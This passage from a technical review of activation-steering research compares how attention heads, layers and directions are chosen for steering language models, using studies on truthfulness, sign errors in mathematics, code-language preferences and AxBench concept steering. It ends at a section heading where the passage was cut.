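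The first-order formula suggests why random heads can do so well. In this model, each head writes to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If that subspace were oriented at random, it would contain a vector whose cosine with the gradient is about $\sqrt{128/4096}\approx 0.18$, compared with a typical $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.016$ for a random direction in the stream. Training can find that vector and make it longer to compensate for the imperfect match.

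The experiment may overstate what random heads can do. Wang and Veitch confined the edit's direction to the chosen heads but let its strength, $a^{\top}o$, depend on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information from a neighbouring head that tracks truthfulness. They allowed this to get closer to the best possible edit, so the experiment tests which heads an edit can change, but not which heads it must take information from.

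### When the choice of heads still helps

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained fixed vectors, whose strength can't depend on other heads. Their method also uses training to choose the heads. It first multiplies every head's output by learned factors, with a penalty that keeps most changes small, and selects the heads whose factors changed most. It then discards the factors and trains a vector to add at each selected head. For comparison, they trained vectors the same way at heads chosen by probes and at random heads. The table shows how often the models ranked the truthful answer first on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, with 3% of heads steered in each case.

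| Intervention | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 28.4% | 29.1% |
| Difference-in-means vectors, probe-chosen heads | 29.7% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Trained vectors, random heads | 55.2% | 46.6% | 54.3% |
| Trained vectors, probe-chosen heads | 56.7% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| Trained vectors, heads chosen by training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 56.7% |

Training the vectors mattered much more than choosing the heads. Trained vectors at random heads beat difference-in-means vectors at probe-chosen heads by 13 to 26 points. The choice of heads still made some difference, especially in Llama 2-7B, where probe-chosen heads beat random ones by 10.5 points. Across this task and two reasoning tasks, trained vectors averaged 69.4% at random heads, 71.9% at probe-chosen heads and 73.4% at heads chosen by training. On the reasoning task about family relationships, random heads beat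 probe-chosen ones in all three models.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and Veitch, who also found a slight advantage for probe-chosen heads on multiple-choice questions. Scoring such questions involves comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, while the main result concerned answers the model wrote itself. A model can assign a higher probability to a truthful answer than to a false one and still write something else.

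In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose attention heads with small autoencoders instead of linear probes, because autoencoders can pick up nonlinear differences between good and bad answers. In the three models where they tested both kinds of vector, the new selection method raised multiple-choice accuracy by 13% to 25% (relative to the old accuracy) with difference-in-means vectors, but by less than 3% with trained ones. The older method had used probes to choose heads for the difference-in-means vectors and training to choose them for the trained vectors, so the trained vectors already had better heads.

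The pattern did not hold when Llama 2-7B-Chat wrote its own answers. The new selection of heads raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 12.7% to 21.4% with trained vectors, and from 3.4% to the same 21.4% with untrained difference-in-means vectors. This is one model with low scores throughout, but it is evidence that the choice of site can matter even for trained vectors.

### Scoring heads on whole replies

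Probes choose heads by what their outputs reveal. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, chose them by what happens when the researcher changes their outputs. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) applies activation patching to long replies. It starts with two nearly identical prompts, such as requests to explain time in prose and in verse, and records the model's reply to each. It then runs the model on the prose prompt, replaces one head's output with its output on the verse prompt, and computes

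$$\log \pi(r_{\text{verse}}\mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}}\mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}).$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $r$ a reply and $z$ the head's output. A high score means patching the head makes the verse reply more likely relative to the prose one. Because the score uses the probability of every token in both replies, researchers don't have to pick one telltale word or have a judge read each patched model's output.

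The team tested steering on three tasks in Qwen-14B, OLMo-13B and SOLAR-10.7B: making the model refuse harmless requests, making it more critical of a haiku the user says they love, and making it answer in verse. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts. The team ranked attention heads using activation patching, attribution patching, zeroing or probes, or at random, and steered the top-ranked heads in three ways. They added a difference-in-means vector, replaced the head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts, or added a vector taken from a trained ReFT module. A steered reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency.

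Across all settings, both kinds of patching succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 34% for probes, 27% for random heads and 26% for zeroing. Zeroing may do badly because it finds heads the model depends on, which aren't necessarily heads that can move it towards the other reply. The following success rates are averages of the reported results for each way of steering.

| Way of steering | Heads chosen by activation patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
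|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| Replacement with an average | 39% | 37% | 27% |
| Vector from ReFT | 31% | 29% | 24% |

Selecting heads causally had a clear advantage over selecting them with probes when the steering vectors were differences in means, but hardly any when the vectors were learned. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that at least one of their three causal rankings was significantly better than a baseline in 94% of comparisons with difference-in-means vectors and 44% with ReFT. The averages may understate how much selection matters for small sets of heads, since they include settings that steered half or all of the heads.

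GCM therefore included a learned intervention among its steering methods, and its result agrees with Wang and Veitch's finding that causal selection helps most when the direction wasn't trained for the site. The team reduced each ReFT module to a single vector and averaged over ten strengths, so the table doesn't establish that learned directions are worse. When they picked the best settings for causally chosen heads, the ReFT vectors reached 100% on all three tasks in Qwen-14B, compared with 94% to 100% for difference-in-means vectors. The ReFT vectors did much worse in SOLAR-10.7B, so neither kind of direction was consistently better.

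Causal selection wasn't always necessary either. Steering a randomly chosen 3% of heads achieved complete success on the haiku task. For some models and tasks, steering all heads worked about as well as steering selected ones, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. On MMLU, the most precise selections tended to cause the largest losses, while gentle steering of all heads caused little loss. This counts against the side-effect claim, at least for these simple behaviours. The team suggests that selection may matter more for controlling several concepts at once or a more specific concept.

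### Restricting what the heads receive

A difference-in-means vector can pick up any accidental difference between the two sets of examples, even at well-chosen heads. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, tried to limit this with LocUS (Localized Unembedding Steering), which restricts both the heads and the directions. It relies on the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into logits and contains one direction for each token. For a given concept, LocUS collects the directions of related words, such as "terrible" and "wonderful" for film reviews. It then measures how well a few of these directions can rebuild each head's output:

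$$e_h = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y_h - UC_h\rVert^2}{\lVert Y_h\rVert^2},$$

where $Y_h$ holds the head's outputs on a set of examples, $U$ holds the word directions, and $C_h$ says how much of each direction to use. LocUS selects every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average, so nobody has to choose how many to steer. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it selected between 32 and 49 heads. At each one, it keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along 20 relevant word directions.

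The score depends on what a head writes, not on what changes when someone alters the head, so it is not causal. It could still plausibly identify heads that are useful for control, because a head that writes along the directions of certain words directly changes those words' logits. A probe, by contrast, may find a head that only carries information about the concept.

Tallini and colleagues tested LocUS on toxicity, film-review sentiment and sycophancy in three models. In eight of the nine cases, it beat both difference-in-means steering applied at every layer and steering through the same number of heads chosen by a probe. MMLU scores barely changed, but fluency fell. In Mistral-7B, LocUS cut positive film reviews from 63% to 0.9%, while steering every layer cut them to 25.4%. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose from 6.8 to 11.6 with LocUS but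 only to 6.9 with every-layer steering. The comparison allowed each method's perplexity to double, so it did not hold this side effect equal.

Choosing the heads accounted for most of the gain. In Mistral-7B, steering the selected heads with unrestricted vectors cut toxic replies from 23.7% to 0.3%. With the restriction, 2.0% of replies were toxic, but the MMLU score was 62.1% rather than 61.2%. The team acknowledges that the method works only for properties that show up in the choice of words.

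The baselines included neither random heads nor a learned intervention. LocUS applies the same total push to a few heads as the method it replaces spreads across all layers, and concentrating that push on random heads might also have worked. Without a trained vector for comparison, we can't tell whether the word directions steer as well as learned ones, or whether training could get the same effect with less damage to fluency. LocUS is evidence that its heads are better than probe-chosen ones for untrained steering, but the site claim is broader than that.

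### Function vectors

Function vectors take the direction as well as the site from a causal analysis. They concern in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", for instance, it translates the next word into Spanish. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to find heads that carry information about the task:

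1. Average each head's output over many prompts for the task, to get $\bar a_h$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "dog" might go with "gato" and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace the head's output with $\bar a_h$, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

$$P(y\mid \tilde p,\, a_h\leftarrow \bar a_h) - P(y\mid \tilde p).$$

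Each head's score is the average of this effect over prompts and tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, used 37 language tasks with 100 prompts each. The function vector for a task is the sum of the top heads' average outputs. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples in the prompt. Building the vector requires examples with correct answers, but no optimiser adjusts it.

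*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which are computed from the model's overall activations on example pairs without searching for the responsible heads. Function vectors did significantly better on every task that required a precise answer, while in-context vectors did better on both tasks that required a general change in behaviour. When the aim was to change a text's sentiment, function vectors steered the model the wrong way.

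This split may arise because the function vector method scores heads by the probability of one right answer. That measure suits translating a word, but it can miss a quality spread over many tokens, which is the problem GCM addresses. Whether in-context vectors worked on the behavioural tasks depended heavily on the examples used to build them. The comparison did not include a learned intervention, so it does not show whether either kind of untrained vector can match one.

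### Changing the computation or only the output

Even when a function vector makes a model give the right answers, the model may not be doing the task in its usual way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first checked this in a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the activation at this bit's token to encode the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. If later computation used the activation, the model should apply the next move to the altered state.

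It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random subspaces. When the team kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. The edit had therefore changed the state the model computed from, not just its answer.

A function vector for the first version also produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new examples. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the successful edit had used, so the two interventions produced similar outputs by changing activations in mostly different directions.

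Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks. If a function vector recreates the state a model reaches when it sees good examples, then copying the activation at the steered layer from a correct prompt into a shuffled one should work. The vector should also still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The table shows each intervention's effect on the preference for the right answer, as a fraction of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and every later one.

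| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions at the same full strength | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

Both predictions were wrong. The function vectors worked only at full strength, which was 77 times the size of the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Llama, the direction still mattered, since no other direction of that size had much effect. In Qwen, three other directions, including one built for a different task, worked better than the task's own function vector, and only the random direction was clearly weaker.

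Two further experiments also gave no evidence that the vector created a lasting representation of the task. When Shih and colleagues added the vector and subtracted it a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared. When they changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

The language experiments covered one task and one layer in each model, and changed the activation only at the last token of the prompt. If a model spreads its representation of the task over several tokens or layers, copying one activation would fail even if the model used that activation. Even so, the result weakens the case for inferring how the steering vector works from how the heads were found. Patching had shown that the heads' outputs could restore the right answer, but the steering vector made from those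 outputs was far larger than any change that would normally occur at that point in the model.

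## Sign errors in mathematics: located but not always steerable

Some mistakes occupy a single token, which makes them easier to trace than truthfulness or style. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as 323 when the right answer was 83. It expanded the determinant into four terms, whose signs should alternate between plus and minus, and wrote

$$-3\,M_1 - (-4)\,M_2 - (-4)\,M_3 - (-3)\,M_4,$$

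where each $M_j$ is the determinant of a smaller matrix. The third term should start with a plus. Since $M_3$ was 30, that term should have contributed −120, but with the wrong sign it contributed +120. The rest of the arithmetic was right, so this one token accounts for the whole error of 240.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) used errors like this to test whether finding where a model makes a decision also shows where it can be changed. Hase and colleagues had asked a similar question about editing facts in the weights, whereas this study changed activations. It covered five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. The rule for integration by parts, $\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$, adds a minus sign each time the model applies it.

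The team collected 1,528 solutions with a wrong sign and 1,725 correct ones. They used 1,000 of these cases to choose layers and settings, and held back the other 2,253 for testing. They fixed six predictions for each model, nearly all with numerical pass marks, before measuring anything on that model's test cases. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed, including one that the model Phi-4 would barely respond to steering.

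### Finding the layers and the direction

In each test, the researchers replayed the model's own solution up to the sign in question and examined the activations at the token just before it. They applied the logit lens at every layer $\ell$ and recorded how far the sign that the model wrote was ahead of the other one:

$$\text{lead}_\ell = \text{logit}_\ell(\text{written sign}) - \text{logit}_\ell(\text{other sign}).$$

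They treated the layer with the largest lead as the point where the model's answer is determined. In all ten combinations of model and task, 70% to 100% of the errors had their largest lead in the last quarter of the layers.

This localizes the errors only loosely. The last quarter of each network contains 10 to 20 layers, and correct signs mostly peaked there too, so a late peak does little to distinguish errors from correct signs. The percentages also exclude about a third of the errors, those in which the written sign trailed or led by less than 2 logits at the final layer. When Agarwal and colleagues counted every determinant error in the test set, the share was 52% for Mistral-Small and 61% for Qwen, though still 95% for Phi-4.

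They narrowed the search with direct logit attribution, which measures an MLP's direct contribution to the lead as the dot product of its output with a direction that separates the two signs. A few late layers stood out in each model, such as layers 77 and 79 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers numbered from 0.

The direction itself comes from the model's output vocabulary and requires no training. If $u_-$ and $u_+$ are the unembedding vectors for the two signs, and $\gamma$ holds the scaling weights that the model applies just before the unembedding, then

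$$d = \gamma \odot (u_- - u_+), \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Pushing the final activation along $\hat d$ makes a minus more likely relative to a plus. At two of the identified layers, the team changed the MLP's output $o$ to

$$o - \alpha\,(o\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes whatever the MLP wrote along the direction. Setting $\alpha=3$, the highest strength in the main tests, reverses that contribution and doubles its size. An MLP that had pushed 2 units towards minus would now push 4 units towards plus.

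### The same intervention in five models

The table compares the share of errors that peaked late with the share of wrong minus signs in the test set that flipped at $\alpha=3$.

| Model | Late peak, determinants | Late peak, integration | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 70% | 41% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 95% | 34% | 70% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97% | 100% | 4% | 4% |
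| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 97% | 35% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 100% | 24% | 40% |

Phi-4 was by far the hardest model to steer despite its late peak, so a late peak is not enough for steering. Some of the other rates are based on few cases. Llama's 93%, for example, is 13 errors out of 14.

Random directions of equal size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across both batches, so the sign direction matters, although beating random directions is a weak test.

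The evidence about layers is weaker. Making the same subtraction in the middle of the network had almost no effect, but the size of the edit depends on how much an MLP already writes along $\hat d$. A middle layer that writes little along it receives only a tiny edit, so the experiment doesn't show that an edit as large as the one made elsewhere would have failed there.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

On determinants in the test set, the subtraction reduced the lead of the wrong minus sign in Phi-4 by 9.0 logits on average, about twice as much as in Llama. But Phi-4 started much further from the point where the sign would flip. In the first batch, the median lead of its wrong signs on determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and even less in Mistral. The subtraction cut Phi-4's lead to about 58% of its original value, which would reduce a lead of 17.8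 logits to about 10.

Agarwal and colleagues also point to redundancy, where several layers contribute to the same decision. Fifteen of Phi-4's late MLPs pushed towards the written sign on determinants, and the two they steered supplied only 19% of that push. The other models had some redundancy too. Outside Llama, removing the sign component from any single layer lowered the average lead by at most 0.63 logits. Removing it from five identified layers at once lowered the lead on determinants by 2.5 logits in Qwen and 4.3 in Llama, much more than removing it from five random layers did on average.

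Redundancy can also come with self-repair, in which the remaining layers change their outputs to compensate for a missing one. If the layers' contributions add up, removing five layers together should have the same effect as the sum of the five separate removals. In Qwen, the strongest single layer accounted for 0.46 logits, so the sum for five layers would be at most 2.3. Removing all five together had a slightly larger effect of 2.5 logits, which hints at some compensation when only one layer is missing.

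In Phi-4, ablating all fifteen contributing MLPs lowered the average lead by only 1.3 logits. When the team removed the sign component from the five identified layers, the lead on test determinants fell by 0.2, compared with 2.7 for random sets of five layers. Since the identified layers mattered less than random ones in this causal test, the result may mean that the readout failed to identify the responsible layers, rather than that a well-located decision can resist steering. The paper's title describes the errors as located, which is true of Phi-4 only if a late peak counts as localization.

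Two other proposed reasons concern what the layers do. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 push towards minus whichever sign the model is about to write. Layer 77 pushes towards plus when the model writes a plus, and errors occur when it doesn't. Steering may have a limited effect because it changes layers 75 and 78 but not layer 77.

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two types of layer. A stamp always pushes towards the same sign, while an amplifier strengthens whichever sign is already ahead. They propose that stamps are easier to steer, but their results don't support this. Llama had the highest flip rate even though its layer 79 is a clear amplifier. The size of one sign's lead over the other explains Phi-4's resistance to steering better than the type of layer does.

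### Removing minus signs, right or wrong

Flipping a sign helps only if the original sign was wrong. The next table shows how the subtraction affected all four kinds of determinant solutions, with both batches combined.

| Model | Wrong minus flipped | Wrong plus flipped | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral | 34% | 55% | 63% | 79% |
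| Phi-4 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama | 35% | 43% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen | 28% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

In every model except Phi-4, the intervention flipped a larger share of correct minus signs than of wrong ones. In Llama, it flipped 131 of 138 correct ones. The direction distinguishes minus from plus, and its construction doesn't take into account whether the sign is correct. Applying it throughout a nearly correct solution would break far more signs than it fixed, because most of the minus signs there are correct.

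The results for plus signs partly fit the distinction between stamps and amplifiers. At a stamp, the MLP pushes towards minus even when the model writes a plus, so reversing its output can only make the plus more likely. This fits Qwen, where none of the 104 wrong plus signs flipped. At an amplifier, the MLP pushes towards plus when the model writes one, and the same formula turns this into a push towards minus. That would explain why 43% of Llama's wrong plus signs flipped, but not why none of its 72 correct ones did.

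Patching gave further evidence that these layers contain little information about mistakes. The team took Llama's solutions with a wrong sign and replaced the MLP output at layer 79 with its average over correct solutions with the same written sign. This fixed only 8 of 189 errors, and doing the same to the attention output at layer 77 fixed none. Apparently, correct and incorrect solutions with the same written sign have such similar average outputs at these layers that patching has little effect, even though steering along a different direction works.

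All of these tests used replayed text, at a position where the researchers already knew the sign was wrong. They scored the sign, not the final answer. In a few cases they let the models continue writing and got similar results, but the solutions were long and often ended without a readable answer when the intervention was strong.

The study also did not test a learned intervention at the same layers, although it suggests LoRA or ReFT as a next step. Training a vector might not produce a much better direction for changing the sign, because at the final layer $\hat d$ already points almost along the gradient of the lead. A trained vector could be long enough to overcome Phi-4's large leads, but a fixed vector would still push right and wrong minus signs the same way. An intervention that depends on the activation might learn to act only on the wrong ones, if the activation contains information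 that is lost in the averages.

### When the search budget changes the verdict

A search for a circuit can fail because no small group of components controls the behaviour, or because the search considered too few candidates. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, showed how much this matters. They studied the tendency of code models to write Python by default, and looked for components that would make them write Rust, C# or PHP instead. They measured the preference at a point where the model had to begin a function:

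$$\Delta = P(\text{tokens that open target-language code}) - P(\text{tokens that open Python code}).$$

For each model and language, they ablated every head and MLP separately and kept the $k$ components with the largest effects. They patched these from a prompt in the target language into a matching Python prompt. Then they searched for a smaller circuit that reproduced 90% of the effect and compared it with 30 random sets of the same size.

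The circuit beat the random sets in 1 of 15 combinations of base model and language with $k=12$, and in 6 of 15 with $k=40$. Testing only the smaller budget would have suggested that the preference is almost never localized. But four of the six successful circuits at $k=40$ moved $\Delta$ by less than 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1, so beating the random sets did not always mean a useful effect.

Kumar and colleagues then steered each circuit's components with difference-in-means vectors. They ran 45 tests across both budgets, including tests of the instruction-tuned models, which used only $k=12$. Steering made target-language code the most likely next token in nine tests. Six of these successes came from the nine circuits that had beaten random sets under patching, and only three came from the other 36. The gap is large, although the tests are not independent because they reuse the same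 models.

The patching and steering results agree partly because the two interventions are similar. At strength 1, steering adds the average difference between the two prompts' activations, which is close to what patching transfers. A causal test of a site is therefore informative here partly because it is already a small trial of steering. Patching alone made the model favour the target language in only 2 of the 45 tests. Steering could succeed more often because it could change the activations more, but four of its nine successes needed at least four times the average difference, and the models' writing often became repetitive in that range.

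The choice of prompts mattered even more than the budget. The gap in $\Delta$ between target-language and Python versions was about 1.6 on the team's constructed prompts, but only about 0.01 on ordinary code scored where each sample happened to end. On the ordinary code, no circuit beat the random sets, and neither patching nor steering worked, because the models were rarely about to choose a language where the samples ended.

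### Layers that are easy to read but hard to steer

Sign errors and programming languages involve a choice between two kinds of token, but Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied a model that had to choose among four actions: calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, answering directly or declining. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognise particular errors, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. When the classifier detected an error, they reran the prompt and added a steering vector for that kind of error at an earlier layer.

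The classifier was about equally accurate across a range of middle layers, but steering became much less effective over the same range. In Qwen3-8B, Li and Li counted the errors that steering moved to the right action, subtracted those it moved to another wrong action, and divided the result by the total number of errors of that kind. Steering at the chosen layer scored 0.276, while adding the same vector at the layer where the classifier read the error scored 0.058. In Phi-3.5-mini, moving the vector to a different layer cut the net number of corrected decisions from 55 to 3.

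These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the layer, because the team had prepared the vector for the original one. In Qwen3-8B, they also kept the vector's absolute size the same when they moved it, although activations can be larger or smaller in other layers. A vector prepared for the second layer might have done better. Still, the results count against choosing a layer just because a classifier can detect the error there.

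Even at a good layer, steering could break correct decisions, as subtracting the sign direction did. In Phi-3.5-mini, it corrected 107 errors but broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions on which the classifier had fired. The classifier's confidence did not predict which correct decisions steering would break. In Qwen3-8B, steering broke none, but the classifier had fired on only six correct decisions.

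Random directions were also a harder baseline to beat here than for sign errors. In Mistral-7B, the intended direction corrected a net 12 decisions, while random directions corrected 29 on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one. These results give little evidence that the method found a useful direction in either model.

### Predicting steerability in advance

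For a choice between two tokens, the first-order formula gives a simple forecast of the strength needed to flip the answer:

$$a_{\text{flip}} \approx \frac{\text{lead}}{\lvert g\cdot v\rvert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the lead at the site and the push along $v$ has the right sign. Researchers can read the lead from the output and compute $g$ with one backward pass, both before they steer anything. Phi-4's large leads would already have suggested that it needed an unusually strong push.

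Agarwal and colleagues tried something close to this on a few of Phi-4's errors. They measured how quickly each lead fell as the strength increased, then used that rate to choose the strength that should just flip the sign, up to a limit of $\alpha=15$. Steering both layers flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors. At high strengths, the lead fell only about half to two thirds as much as a linear forecast would predict. The forecast can therefore identify the hard cases, but it underestimates the strength they need.

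When the aim is a broader change in style or personality, there may be no single pair of tokens to measure. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, instead predicted good layers from the examples used to build a steering vector, without looking for a circuit. For each concept, such as apathy, they had GPT-5 write five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions, and combined every pair with every question. This gave $N=500$ differences between activations at the last token of the prompt. They scaled each difference to length one and defined a layer's alignment as the average cosine similarity between them:

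$$A_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat v_i\cdot \hat v_j.$$

The measure shows how much of the differences survives averaging, because the average of the scaled vectors has a squared length of

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat v_i\right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)A_\ell.$$

With 500 examples, an alignment of 0.25 gives an average of length 0.5, while an alignment of 0.04 gives an average of length about 0.2 because the examples mostly cancel out. This extends Braun and colleagues' finding that consistent differences are associated with better steering by using consistency to compare layers.

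Layers with high alignment were more likely to steer well. The team searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in each of three models, using either all layers or only the 15 with the highest alignment. With the restriction, a search took an average of 8.2 trials to reach 95% of its best score, down from 13.7. Any restriction to fewer layers might shorten a search, but this one hardly changed the best score, so it usually kept the good layers. The restriction noticeably reduced steering quality in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

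Alignment measures how much the examples agree, not how later layers respond to steering. It suits difference-in-means vectors, which depend on that agreement, but a trained vector might work better at a layer with low alignment. For untrained steering, alignment is a low-effort alternative to mechanistic localization. Layers chosen by circuit analysis would have to outperform those chosen by alignment to support the site claim.

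Robertson and colleagues also tried to predict which concepts would be hard to steer, using a measure they call granularity, which is the average similarity between differences from the same question divided by the overall alignment. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, the granularity is 2, which means that the direction is consistent within each question but changes between questions, so a single vector can only approximate it. Higher granularity was correlated with lower best scores (−0.46) and longer searches (0.44), but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in either.

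## Steering towards a concept: dictionary features against learned directions

After choosing a layer, researchers still need a direction. For example, to make a model bring baseball into its replies, they could add the direction of an SAE feature labelled "baseball" to the activations, or they could train a vector on replies that mention baseball. If they apply both vectors at the same layer and tune both strengths in the same way, any difference in the results comes from the direction, so the comparison directly tests the direction claim.

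Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 to compare SAE features with learned directions on hundreds of concepts. The SAE features did badly. Two other teams have since replied that the features can do much better, and the dispute is largely about which features to use and how to label them.

### How AxBench scores a steered reply

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31. For each layer they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for SAE features, so every concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it.

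The methods that learn from examples used 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, at a total cost of less than a cent, and the Gemma model itself wrote 72 ordinary replies. To test a steering method, the team gave the steered model 10 everyday instructions, such as requests for advice or information, at 14 steering strengths. They used half of the instructions to pick the best strength for each concept and the other half to score the method at that strength.

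Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$), and how fluent it was ($f$). The total is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the ratings is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same ratings and published some of the scored replies. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma-2-9B correctly said that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then warned the user about excessive drinking. The reply got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored $3/(0.5+0.5+1) = 1.5$. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. That reply got 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 0, compared with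 1 under an ordinary average.

A method therefore can't score high by forcing the concept into replies that lose fluency or ignore instructions. The score doesn't measure other damage, such as lost knowledge. Averages tend to be low because many replies score 0. An average of 0.165, for instance, could mean that about one reply in six scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

### What AxBench found

| Method | Average | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 |
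|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
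| Trained fixed vector | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

Prompting did best overall. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the team put that prompt before the instruction. LoRA and LoReFT also did well, but they have more parameters and the changes they make depend on the input, so they differ from steering with an SAE feature in more than the direction used.

The most useful comparison is with ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. It trains a single vector $w$ both to detect a concept and to produce it. The detection score for the activation $h_i$ at position $i$ is

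$$s_i = \max(0,\ w\cdot h_i).$$

During training, the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text sets the strength of the push:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}s_j\Big)\,w.$$

The loss rewards the model for predicting replies that contain the concept, and penalises detection scores outside the top $k$. At test time the team dropped the top-$k$ rule and added $\alpha w$, as they did with an SAE feature. Both vectors had length one and were added at the same layer, and the team chose $\alpha$ separately for each concept.

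ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as the SAE features on average. It also won 81.8% of the comparisons on individual concepts (counting a tie as half a win), so its lead doesn't come from a handful of easy concepts. Stronger steering reduced instruction-following with every method, but at any given level of instruction-following, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept best. Even difference-in-means vectors beat the SAE features in 58.7% of comparisons.

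However, SAE features did beat some methods that learned from labelled data. They beat linear probes, which learn to detect a concept but not to produce it. They also beat the trained fixed vector, which did worst of all even though gradient descent had fitted it to produce the desired replies. The test procedure may have lowered this vector's score. Training had already fitted its length, but the test multiplied it by a further strength, as it did the other vectors, and perhaps none of the 14 settings came close to the strength used in training. Testing the direction claim still means comparing SAE features with the best learned vector available, and in AxBench the features clearly did worse.

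Learned steering has also improved since then. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) introduced RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), which uses preferences between replies to train an intervention that brings a concept in or keeps it out. On AxBench, with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat every existing steering method that learns by predicting the desired replies, including ReFT-r1, and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. When used to keep a concept out, it also kept working under adversarial prompts that defeated an instruction in the prompt. An SAE feature that only matched ReFT-r1 would therefore still perform worse than RePS.

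### Better detectors did not steer better

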